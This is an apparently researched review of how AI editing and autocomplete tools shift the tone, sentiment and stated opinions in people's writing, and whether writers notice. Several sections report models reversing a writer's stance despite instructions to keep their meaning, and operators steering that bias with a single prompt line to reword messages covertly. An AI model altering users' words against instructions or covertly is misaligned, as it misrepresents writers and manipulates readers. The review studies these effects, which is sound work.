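Wang, Eshghi, Ding and Gopal reported in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 that AI rephrasing weakens both positive and negative emotion. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, they compared 50,000 tweets about climate change with AI-rephrased versions. Strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both moved toward neutral, as did Amazon product reviews. The effect persisted across models, and even when the researchers instructed the model to preserve the original sentiment.

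According to Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment*, an earlier version of the study scored the tweets with VADER, a dictionary-based tool for rating sentiment. Scoring 50,000 tweets this way is easy, but a word list can miss tone. Dana's sharpened email has hardly any emotional words, and the main changes from her original are that it drops "please" and says "I need". Sam would probably notice a bigger difference in tone than the VADER scores would show.

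In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three AI models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. General revisions raised the density of positive words by 37–54% and of negative words by 24–38%. When the students revised their own essays, emotional words of any kind typically changed by less than 5%.

These results can both be true. Abdulhai and colleagues counted positive and negative words separately, whereas a sentiment score usually reflects the balance between them. An edit that adds both "promising" and "alarming" to a paragraph makes it more emotional by their count but leaves its sentiment score about as neutral as before. Essays also contain less emotional language than tweets to begin with, so editing has less to remove.

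In the results from human readers, hope and excitement rose while anger and disgust fell, which doesn't exactly match either pattern. One explanation that also fits the tweets is that AI models shift all text toward the same calm, mildly cheerful style. A furious tweet would become less angry and a gushing one less enthusiastic, while a dry paragraph about tax would become more optimistic. Xu, Zhu and colleagues found a similar tendency when four models continued or replied to climate posts. The models weakened negative emotion and often replaced it with a neutral or positive tone. If this explanation is right, the same software could make Dana's blunt emails sound warmer and her affectionate ones more reserved.

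### When the meaning moves too

There is strong evidence that software can change a message's tone, but the first premise also requires the content to stay the same, which is harder to show.

Sourati and colleagues had three older models rewrite thousands of texts, and 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original, according to Nature Asia. This is somewhat reassuring, but such scores can miss small changes that matter a great deal. Two emails that differ only in whether the deadline is Tuesday or Thursday would probably score as nearly identical.

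Abdulhai and colleagues describe a student who had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, instructed to edit only the grammar, reversed the first claim to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the argument no longer makes sense. It also deleted "perhaps", which makes the student sound more certain. The prompts in this part of the study included an expert's feedback on the essay, which may have led the model to change more than the grammar.

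In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured on a larger scale how AI editing shifts the position a text expresses. They gave nine models real Twitter posts on six contested topics and asked them to improve each post, polish it or make it more engaging, while "keeping the user's voice and meaning". Software classifiers then scored each version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They defined bias as the edited score minus the original score.

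The bias mostly ran in one direction on each topic. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, pushed posts toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism. That analysis left out posts that changed sides completely, on the grounds that their authors would be unlikely to share them. Some of those flips were very common:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against |
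| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, did much better, but it still flipped nearly one in five anti-feminist posts. Random classifier errors can't explain such lopsided numbers.

However, the classifiers may systematically mistake cheerfulness for support, which might explain part of these shifts. In one example, a Hillary Clinton voter jokingly asks her to stop emailing. Qwen3 32B rewrote this as a more cheerful joke with the same content, and the score rose from 0.72 to 0.98. No human readers rated these posts, so it is hard to know how many of the shifts are changes of opinion rather than mood.

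Other edits clearly changed the opinion expressed, and they show how polishing the tone can do this. A sarcastic post called cracking ice "SO ALARMING" and ended with the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". A Ministral model rewrote it as a sincere warning about Arctic ice with the hashtag "#ClimateAction". The post expressed the writer's position through sarcasm, so removing the sarcasm reversed the position. Similarly, a model that removes the hostility from a post may leave very little of the objection.

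Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, found that models also exaggerate moderate opinions. They asked a model to argue for a stated position on one of 112 propositions, then asked a fresh copy to work out the position from the argument. By default, none of the nine models recovered the original position on a five-point scale more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 almost always recovered "Agree strongly" but recovered plain "Agree" only 15% of the time. The models wrote from scratch and the main experiment had no human readers, so it is weaker evidence about editing, but it fits with the finding that AI-assisted writers seem more extreme.

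Abdulhai and colleagues found a shift toward neutrality in a separate experiment, in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by heavy AI users were 69% more likely to take no side. The participants chose how much to use the AI, so people with no strong opinion may have relied on it more. In the experiments that found more extreme writing, the model already had the writer's position.

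### What a simulation adds

Tsirtsis and colleagues also used a mathematical model to explore what would happen if a biased AI editor reworded messages between many people at once. They didn't measure anyone's opinion in this part of the paper.

In the model, each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. At every step, their new opinion is a weighted average of that starting point and what their contacts appear to think:

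$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, y_j(t)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how stubborn person *i* is, $W_{ij}$ is how much person *j* influences them, and $y_j$ is *j*'s opinion after the AI has edited it. In the simplest version, the edit pulls every opinion toward a fixed point $\nu$:

$$y = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

A smaller *m* means a stronger pull. Suppose the average opinion is 0.5, the AI pulls toward 0.9, and *m* is 0.8. A single round of editing moves the average by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. But people then adopt some of what they read, post again, and have those posts edited too. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the final shift is the one-off shift multiplied by

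$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

With a stubbornness of 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, so the average ends up near 0.63 instead of 0.58. When people are very stubborn, the multiplier falls below 1 and the network reduces the bias.

The researchers then ran simulations on the structure of real social networks, using an editing function estimated from Gemma's edits. When 60% of users in the Twitter network had all their posts on abortion edited, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That was the largest ratio they found, and a ratio can be large because the original bias was small. The simulation also assumes that readers take the edited opinions at face value and hear about the topic only from people in the network.

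The simulation shows one way small changes could add up over time, as the DePaul researchers suspected, but no one has yet tested whether people behave this way.

### Choosing the direction

In these studies, AI edits shifted tone in a particular direction without anyone requesting it. A company that switches on automatic polishing for its staff would therefore change how they come across, probably making them sound more confident and cheerful. A model's stated opinions do not reliably predict the direction of its edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the two (*r* = 0.41). The models spoke favourably of atheism, for example, but tended to make posts less favourable to it.

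An operator could change the direction of the bias by adding a single sentence to the model's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with Gemma, using sentences such as "You strongly support conservative views". As the added sentence became more conservative, Gemma's bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also found an example in a real product, X's "Explain this post" button, which uses the AI model Grok to add context beneath people's posts. They ran X's published instructions for the button on 78 posts about abortion and found that Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to a guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have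 intended this effect. The button doesn't change the original post, so this isn't covert rewording, but a similar instruction could bias an editing tool.

It seems easier to get a model to shift a text in a chosen direction than to stop it from shifting the text at all. Models still shifted texts when told to keep the meaning or sentiment, and Röttger and colleagues had no success with a prompt asking models to preserve the writer's stance. This would help anyone who wanted to reword messages covertly. If Dana's emails started to sound oddly warm, an investigator would struggle to tell whether someone had instructed the model to add warmth or it had done so by default.

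An attacker who wanted to make Dana sound cold would be working against those habits, but they are unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since people in Fu and colleagues' diary study could get an assertive message by asking for one. The size of the effect is unknown because none of these experiments had readers rate messages that an operator had deliberately made colder.

It is also unclear how well these numbers apply to private messages. The texts were mostly political opinions, with some essays and reviews, and the readers didn't know the writers the way Sam knows Dana. A three-sentence request for missing figures also gives software less room to add optimism.

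The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study also saw the AI text and could correct it, whereas in the most worrying cases of covert rewording Dana would see nothing. But that check had little effect. The distortions were much the same when the researchers repeated their analysis with the AI's original paragraphs, including those the writers had rejected.

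## Whether writers notice altered words, and how the alteration affects them

A writer who rereads an email that software has covertly reworded has to realise for herself that the words aren't hers. Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they secretly changed the tone of people's emails and then checked whether the writers noticed. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave people a false record of a choice they had just made.

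### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants reported the switch only 13% of the time, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), a critique of this line of research. The rest of the time, they appeared to accept the wrong photograph and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect Johansson and Hall call choice blindness.

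In a later version that used text, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012, *Lifting the Veil of Morality*) asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there, exposing reversed versions of some of the statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that mass surveillance of email ought to be forbidden now appeared to agree that it ought to be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

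Participants noticed the reversal straight away in 34% of the trials with general moral principles and 49% of those with topical issues. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said. The undetected reversals moved people's positions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People who felt strongly about a statement were more likely to notice, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had chosen either end of the scale.

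Other researchers have used the same method with different material. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, experimenters altered three sympathy ratings given by each of 88 people. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, experimenters moved people's marks on a 96-millimetre scale by an average of 56 millimetres. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers and then justify their choice, but four times out of 20 the page showed the answer they had rejected when they came to justify it. One pair of answers explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that linked him to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, as "specific and accurate".

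| What the experimenters altered | Share of alterations that people noticed or corrected at the time |
| --- | --- |
| Choice between two faces (2005) | 13% |
| Agreement with moral principles (Hall and colleagues) | 34% |
| Agreement with topical moral issues (Hall and colleagues) | 49% |
| Sympathy ratings (*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*) | 41% |
| Answers to a questionnaire (*Self-delivered misinformation*) | 61% |
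| Choice between two AI-written answers (Wu) | 9% |

The range is too wide to give Dana a single figure. People seem to notice changes to their own opinions more often than changes to a choice between two things they have only just seen, which is encouraging for her. However, making the choice matter more to participants doesn't reliably help them notice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that adolescents noticed 11% of swaps when the choice was relevant to them and 10% when it wasn't.

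### Noticing without objecting

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues that many people notice when their choice has been swapped but don't say so. Researchers in Tübingen asked 41 people to pick the more beautiful of two photographs and then, in eight trials each, showed them the one they had rejected. Participants spoke up in 56% of these trials. After the researchers explained the trick and showed them all the pairs again, participants identified most of the other swaps, which brought the total to 92%. Their pupils had also widened in trials where they kept quiet, a sign of surprise or arousal.

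Some participants who reported swaps later may have inferred them rather than noticed them at the time. Someone who sees both photographs again can work out which one they would have chosen, remember which one they had to explain, and conclude that the experimenter must have swapped them. But 30 of the 41 mentioned the changes before the researchers explained anything, so most people had noticed at least some. Noticing was also easier than usual because half of the pictures participants had to explain were the wrong ones. Only 10 of the 41 said anything on the first swap.

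In other experiments, people were also more likely to report noticing the changes later than at the time. The adolescents' detection rate rose from about 10% to more than 50% when the researchers asked them afterwards. In Wu's experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who described them at the end but hadn't objected to any when they happened.

In Tübingen, nine of the ten participants who never objected said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Dana couldn't assume that at the office, and would also have more reason to speak up about a false email. But most of those who objected only some of the time said they had thought they pressed the wrong key, and Dana could assume the same. Almost none of Hall and colleagues' participants suspected a trick, and the ones who noticed said things like "I must have misread". In *Self-delivered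 misinformation*, people corrected most of the altered answers, yet only eight of the 54 participants suspected tampering.

So Dana might well notice that an email sounds harsher than she remembers, but she would more likely decide that she had been in a hurry than suspect the software. This resembles the default trust that truth-default theory describes, except that she is trusting a record of her own words.

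Dana probably remembers her email better than the participants in these experiments remembered what they had chosen, because she composed the sentences herself, whereas they had ticked boxes or picked between other people's texts. But a change of tone may be harder to notice than the changes the experimenters made. They reversed what people had said, while a sharper tone leaves Dana's request and deadline as they were, so she could check every fact in the email and find nothing wrong.

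Accepting a false record can also change what people think afterwards, though the evidence is mixed. Wu cites experiments in which people later preferred the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and one in Sweden in which reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar experiment in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change, so the false record may not have fully convinced them.

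### Hearing an altered version of one's own voice

The best evidence that covert changes can affect a person's own mood comes from speech. In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states* (2016), Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues had people read a short story aloud while listening to themselves through headphones. Software made their voices sound happier, sadder or more fearful. A control group heard their voices unaltered.

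The changes were subtle. *DAVID* (Rachman, Liuni and colleagues, 2017) describes the software, which raises the speaker's pitch by half a semitone for "happy", lowers it slightly for "sad" and adds a tremble for "afraid". It does this in under 20 milliseconds, so the speaker can keep talking normally.

About 100 people took part, according to Science Friday's *The Emotive Power of Voice*. They rated their mood before and after reading, and the researchers didn't tell them that the ratings and the reading were part of the same experiment, which makes a demand effect less likely. Only 16 people (14%, according to a follow-up paper) said they could tell that something had changed their voices, and the researchers left them out of the mood results. Among the rest, people whose voices were made to sound happier reported more positive moods than the control group, and those whose voices were made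 to sound sadder reported sadder moods. Skin conductance, a measure of arousal, also changed in line with the emotion.

Aucouturier and colleagues explain this with self-perception theory, which holds that people often infer their own feelings the way they infer other people's, by observing behaviour. On this account, a speaker who hears a cheerful voice and takes it for her own concludes that she must be fairly cheerful, without anyone having to persuade her.

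If that is right, the effect should disappear when people realise that the voice isn't really theirs. Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Vocal signals only impact speakers’ own emotions when they are self-attributed*. They asked 48 people to talk through how they would feel in 36 situations, such as receiving good or bad news. The software switched between happy, sad and unaltered voices every four situations, which made the alteration easier to notice, and 17 people (35%) noticed it.

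The 31 participants who didn't notice the alteration expected to feel better when they heard the happy voice than when they heard their unaltered one (*d* = 0.51). That *d* makes the effect look bigger than it would feel to any one person, because it appears to come from dividing by the spread of participants' averages, which vary less than single ratings do. Relative to the ordinary variation in a person's own ratings, the shift was 0.16 standard deviations. The sad voice didn't make people expect to feel worse, but it made them less sure of their answers. Among the 17 who noticed, the altered voices had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

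This supports self-perception, but not conclusively. The researchers couldn't assign people at random to notice, so the 17 may have differed from the others in some other way. Across all 48 participants, the altered voice had no significant effect on how good or bad they expected to feel. Participants were also predicting their feelings about imaginary situations. A better-known related effect, in which an artificially induced smile was supposed to improve mood, failed to replicate in many laboratories. Goupil and colleagues suggest that people may have been too aware of the trick for it to work.

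An email that software changes after Dana presses "send" is very different from an altered voice, which a speaker hears continuously as she talks and can hardly avoid listening to. Dana gets no such signal to draw a conclusion from. If she never sees the edit, it can affect her only through the replies. The rewording has to change how Sam answers, and his answer then has to change how Dana feels, so her mood will probably move less than his unless he reacts strongly.

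Self-perception could still apply if Dana sees the altered words and takes them for her own. She might reread the sharpened email on Wednesday and decide that she must have been annoyed with Sam. Dictation comes closer to the voice experiment, because the software can add a "please" before the speaker has seen any text. No published study appears to have tested whether either situation would change anyone's mood.

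### Edits that the writer can see

Writers may miss unwanted changes even when the software shows them the result. Röttger and colleagues found that writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. When the researchers asked which version they would rather use to communicate their opinion, writers chose the AI paragraph over their own in 63% of cases.

Paid participants may have edited little because they wanted to finish. Haste is a weaker explanation for their preference for the AI paragraph, because both paragraphs already existed and choosing their own took no extra effort. In 52% of the cases where writers preferred the AI paragraph, the reason they gave was that it reflected their opinion better than the paragraph they had written.

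Many of the same writers disliked what the AI was doing when the researchers described it in general terms. On a 100-point acceptability scale, they gave an average of 81 to AI making their writing clearer, but only 35 to AI making their political opinions seem more extreme. The AI had done both. To test whether writers accepted the second change because they didn't know about it, the researchers warned some of a new group of 669 writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. These writers saw the warning before they edited and again before they chose a version. It had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which version they preferred.

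Perhaps the writers decided that the extra clarity was worth it. Or they may have agreed that AI exaggerates people's opinions but missed the exaggeration in the paragraph in front of them, which would be easy to do because the average distortion was only a few points. The researchers' test doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, if Dana's software showed her the softened email before sending it, she would probably approve it, and she might like it better than her own.

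### Suggestions that change what writers think

Autocomplete can also influence writers by offering words before they have finished deciding what to say. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

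*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total, on topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should be allowed to vote. As before, participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, and most were unaware that the suggestions were biased. *Science Advances* published the results in March 2026.

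According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Reading the suggestions may have been enough to cause the shift. Self-perception, in which people infer their opinions from what they have written, can't easily explain it, since these people hadn't written the assistant's words.

Warnings didn't help here either. The researchers told some participants before the task that the AI would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". But warnings about AI bias can work in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. Some first read that its training data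 favoured the political party they opposed, and the chatbot was less persuasive to them. That warning gave people a reason to distrust a chatbot that was openly arguing with them, whereas a writer who is busy with a sentence may not think of autocomplete suggestions as arguments.

To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, had 19 people write with an opinionated assistant, then played each session back to them and asked what they had been thinking. They also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The assistant typically offered a suggestion when the writer paused for about two seconds, which is often when someone is working out what to say next. Writers then stopped to judge the suggestion and tended to ask themselves whether they agreed with it. If they did, they built on it and didn't write whatever they might have thought of on their own.

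The logs fit this account. When the assistant raised a topic, that topic was more likely to appear in the finished text, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted directly. Some of this link could run the other way, because the assistant bases its suggestions on what the writer has typed and may predict what the writer was going to say. Given the interviews, influence is the more likely explanation for at least part of the link. Writers said they felt in full control because they could always change the text.

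None of these experiments tested covert rewording, because the writers saw every suggestion. The suggestions also supplied opinions and arguments, which a change from "please send" to "I need" does not. The experiments do show that feeling in control is poor evidence that the software had no influence. They also point to a limit on unseen edits, since an assistant can't change Dana's views with words she never reads.

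### Where a changed email would surface

Dana's chance of discovering a covert edit depends a great deal on where the software makes it. Suppose something sharpens her Monday email about the March report, so that "Please send them by noon on Thursday" becomes "I need them by noon on Thursday". The two of them could then find the following copies:

| Where they look | Changed on Dana's computer before sending | Changed on the mail server | Changed only on Sam's computer screen |
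| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana's sent folder | Sharpened | Usually original | Original |
| Sam's inbox, on his computer | Sharpened | Sharpened | Sharpened |
| Sam's inbox, on his phone | Sharpened | Sharpened | Original |
| Dana's email quoted below Sam's reply | Sharpened | Sharpened, unless the software changes it back | Probably original |

If the software changes the message before sending it, every copy contains the altered wording, and Dana can only detect the change from memory. This case most resembles the choice-blindness experiments. Checking her sent folder would falsely reassure her that she had written the harsher version.

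A change made on the mail server is easier to prove because it leaves two versions of the message. Suppose Sam sends the figures on Wednesday with a cooler note than usual. The altered version of Dana's email is quoted below his note, but many email programs collapse quoted text. Dana already has the figures, so she has little reason to expand it. If she does, she still has to notice that "please" is missing before she would think to check her sent folder, where the original would prove the change.

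Software that handles mail in both directions could prevent even this by restoring Dana's wording in the quoted text before it reaches her. Dana would then see only her original, and Sam would see only the sharpened version. They would have to compare the two through another channel to find the discrepancy. For example, Sam might phone to ask whether she was annoyed with him, and read the email out to her if she said she had asked nicely. He could also send her a screenshot in a chat.

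A harsher email is more likely to lead to that phone call than a softer one. Sam has no reason to ring Dana about "hope your week is going well!", although he may find it odd if she never writes like that. But Dana would probably spot that line at once in a quoted reply, because it is a whole sentence she didn't write. The sharpened version mostly reuses her own words, so she could easily miss the change.

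Writers are also more likely to notice the rewording the more often it happens. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people detected 35% of first alterations and 47% of third ones. Even at Wu's low rate of 9% per alteration, someone who saw 20 altered messages would have only about a 15% chance of missing them all (0.91^20), if each detection were independent. They probably aren't quite independent, because 39 of the 50 participants in Wu's experiment missed all four swaps, compared with about 34 expected under independence. Some people seem to be consistently less alert than others. The calculation also assumes that Dana sees the altered text each time. If she never rereads her sent mail or the quotes below people's replies, she could miss hundreds of changes.

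## How strongly reading a text changes mood

Suppose nobody notices the change, and Sam reads the sharpened version of Dana's email about the March report. The rewording can affect his judgement through his mood only if reading the email makes him feel worse. Psychologists have been changing people's moods in experiments since at least the 1960s and can do it reliably, but they usually use much stronger material than an email and often ask participants to try to feel the mood. One edited email probably has a much smaller effect.

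### How a mood induction works

The psychologist Emmett Velten introduced one of the most widely used procedures for inducing a mood in 1968. Participants read a series of sentences about themselves and try to feel the mood each one suggests (Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues, 2019, *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures*). The gloomy group reads statements such as "I have too many bad things in my life", the cheerful group reads about feeling elated, and a control group reads dull facts such as "Utah is the Beehive State". Everyone then reports their mood. In Velten's own experiment, the cheerful group also wrote faster and made more spontaneous remarks.

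Participants have less to do when they watch a film clip. In *I'm Sad You're Sad*, Hancock, Gee and colleagues (2008) showed students a five-minute scene from *Sophie's Choice* in which a mother has to give up one of her children to the Nazis. On a scale from 1 to 5, their negative feelings averaged 2.74 afterwards, compared with 1.37 among students who had watched two friends making small talk.

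In other procedures, people read an emotional story, imagine themselves in a scripted scene, or recall an emotional event from their own lives, sometimes with matching music. Zhang, Yu and Barrett (2014) tested four procedures on 38 students in *How does this make you feel?*, including scripted imagery and recall with music, and all four worked.

Researchers mostly measure mood by asking people how they feel. Participants might rate how "joyful" or "lonely" they feel right now from 0 to 4, or mark a line that runs from "not at all" to "extremely" happy. These ratings are open to demand effects: people can easily guess the purpose of a page of sad sentences, and may report the mood they think is expected. Mageras, McGinn and Quigley (2026), in *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness*, added questions about sadness, anxiety and calm, partly to hide their interest in happiness.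 Some researchers also record frowning or skin conductance, which are harder to fake.

### Why the laboratory average is too high for email

*The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of procedures meant to change people's feelings, covering 874 samples and 53,509 participants. The average effect was very large, at 1.32 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, about 91% of people who went through a procedure would be past the control group's average in the intended direction. Mageras and colleagues report that the same meta-analysis found an average effect of 1.59 for procedures meant to produce negative feelings and 0.91 for those meant to produce positive ones.

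Much of this effect comes from the material. A story about a mother losing her child is far sadder than a report with two missing figures, and less emotional material changes mood less. Among the procedures for improving mood, jokes had an effect size below 0.5, as did music without instructions to feel a certain way. Film clips with such instructions had the largest effects overall.

Being told to try to feel a mood may change it more than reading a text does. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues gave 445 people an eight-minute procedure that began with video clips. In the second half everyone heard music, while some people read Velten statements and others closed their eyes and tried to enter the mood. Compared with neutral versions, the cheerful procedure raised happiness by 1.35 standard deviations and the gloomy one raised sadness by 1.28. Mood did not differ significantly between the people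 who read and those who closed their eyes, so these large effects don't show that reading the statements changed mood. The effects also may not carry over to email, because people opening a message aren't told to try to feel a certain way.

Demand effects, in which participants report the mood they think the experimenter wants, could also inflate the average. Researchers have tested for them in Velten's procedure, with mixed results. People can fake a mood when an experimenter tells them to, but that doesn't prove that they do so unprompted. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues found that a general wish to give socially acceptable answers couldn't explain the results of their own experiment. That is reassuring, but such a wish is somewhat different from guessing what an experimenter wants.

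Studies are also less likely to be published when their mood induction fails. If researchers want to know how sadness affects memory and their sad film doesn't make anyone sad, they will struggle to publish the paper. Göritz and Moser (2006), in *Web-based mood induction*, looked for this bias by reanalysing an earlier meta-analysis. The average correlation between the procedure and people's mood was .48 in papers that used a mood induction to study something else, and .37 in papers that tested the procedures themselves, which had something to report even when a procedure failed. With groups of equal size, those correlations correspond to a *d* of about 1.1 and 0.8. Joseph and colleagues' average may contain a similar bias.

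### Text on its own, read online

Online experiments are closer to Sam's situation, because participants sit at their own computers and can stop paying attention. Göritz and Moser tested Velten statements, photographs and recall of personal memories over the internet, and compared each with a group that did nothing. The statements and photographs lowered people's moods but failed to raise them, and recalling memories did neither.

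Göritz later tested other material online. Cartoons cheered people up but jokes didn't. Short emotional texts with pictures could raise or lower mood. Making associations with emotional words did not reliably change participants' moods in either direction. This is a little reassuring about software that only swaps single words, but words in an email can concern the reader more directly than words on a list. "I need them" in Dana's email, for example, is about what she wants from Sam.

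The best evidence for plain text comes from *Plain Texts as an Online Mood-Induction Procedure* (Verheyen and Göritz, 2009), which tested six short texts against two control groups. The texts changed mood in the intended direction, as measured by a single question, and again worked better for lowering mood than for raising it. The researchers also tried measures that didn't ask people how they felt. Ratings of how pleasant uncommon words seemed were promising, but estimates of how likely bad events were did not work. So a short text can change how people feel without any film or music. However, the researchers chose these texts to change mood, whereas an office email about missing figures is not meant to do that.

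Positive moods seem particularly hard to produce online. A 2015 meta-analysis by Ferrer and colleagues found no reliable effect of internet procedures meant to make people happy, although it included only three such studies. Mageras and colleagues later showed 166 Americans a clip from a film such as *When Harry Met Sally* or *Dead Poets Society*. Happiness rose by *d* = 0.43, but many viewers reported no increase. Everyone watched a clip chosen to make people happy, so some of the rise may have come from viewers guessing the study's purpose.

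The ratings that Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues collected for individual Velten statements show a similar asymmetry. In their study, 106 people imagined that each statement applied to them and rated how they felt while reading it, from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy). Neutral statements averaged 5.74, negative ones 3.15 (2.59 points lower) and positive ones 6.84 (only 1.10 points higher). One statement written to be neutral, "From time to time I use the internet for finding information", scored 6.52. The positive statements, about things like having a wonderful life, averaged only 0.32 points more than that, so "hope your week is going well!" probably won't do much for Sam's mood.

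### Messages from another person

An email can affect mood more than its words suggest because it comes from someone the reader has to deal with. In *What Makes Us Feel Good or Bad*, people in a mock job interview received positive or negative feedback from a supposed expert, which changed how good or bad they felt by *d* = 0.8. Praise and criticism had equally large effects, so the stronger response to negative material in other experiments may not apply to personal feedback. But praise and criticism differ in content, not just wording. Sam would feel bad if Dana told him he was unsuited to his job, however nicely she put it.

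The students who watched *Sophie's Choice* then chatted by text for 15 minutes with another student, who had watched the small talk and didn't know about the sad film. The 44 pairs included a control group in which neither student had seen anything sad. Afterwards, the partners of the saddened students rated their mood at 4.86 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.62 in the control group. The difference is about *d* = 0.7, based on the printed standard deviations. With so few pairs, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 1.3.

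This shows that one person's bad mood can affect another through text alone, but it doesn't separate the effect of tone from other differences in the messages. The saddened students wrote less (an average of 213 words, compared with 278) and took longer over each message. They may also have told sadder stories, since the researchers asked each pair to discuss something worrying one of them. Hancock, Gee and colleagues checked whether partners felt worse when the other student used more sad, anxious or angry words. The correlations were in that direction but weren't statistically significant, so it isn't clear what caused the mood to spread.

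*Hot Buttons and Time Sinks* (Butts, Becker and Boswell, 2015) provides a useful estimate of how mood varies with the tone of ordinary work messages. Over a week, 341 workers reported on the latest work message they had received after hours. They rated its tone, and the anger and happiness they had felt after reading it, on five-point scales. When someone rated a message one point more negative than their own average, they reported 0.29 points more anger (about 0.4 standard deviations) and 0.45 points less happiness (about 0.5 standard deviations).

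The researchers didn't change any messages, so some of this link may come from people in a bad mood finding messages harsher. Butts and colleagues reduced this problem by having five scholars of emotion rate 186 messages that participants had agreed to share. A message that the scholars rated one point more negative went with 0.20 points more anger and 0.27 points less happiness. The recipients' moods couldn't affect the scholars' ratings, so the link can't all come from irritable readers.

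Even so, the harsher messages often differed from the friendlier ones in content as well as tone. The message that the scholars rated most negative told workers to explain themselves if their shift fell short of a target. Workers who had missed the target might have disliked that message in any tone.

The link between tone and anger was strongest when the message came from a supervisor the recipient considered abusive, and it was not significant when the recipient didn't consider the supervisor abusive. If Sam trusts Dana, one sharp email might not make him angry.

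### Whether readers make an email sound worse

The rewording might matter more if email itself makes tone seem more negative. Byron (2008), in *Carrying too heavy a load?*, argued that readers often take work emails as more negative or more neutral than the writer intended. Friendly messages would then seem neutral and neutral ones unfriendly. In an article from the Academy of Management, Byron attributes this to writers hearing their own tone of voice in their heads as they type, which readers don't hear.

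If Byron is right, Sam will fail to notice some of the warmth in the softened email and will read the sharpened one as colder than it is. Software that softened everyone's messages would then improve moods less than its makers hoped, and software that sharpened them would do more harm than an outsider might expect. Byron's argument was theoretical, though, and offered as hypotheses for others to test.

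Sillars and Zorn (2021), in *Hypernegative interpretation of negatively perceived email at work*, asked 276 workers in Australia and New Zealand to paste in an email from a colleague that they had found negative. The recipients rated the emails' negativity at 5.09 on a seven-point scale, while three outside raters who saw only the emails rated it at 4.50. The gap was about twice as large for recipients with less authority than the sender (0.82 points) as for those with more (0.41).

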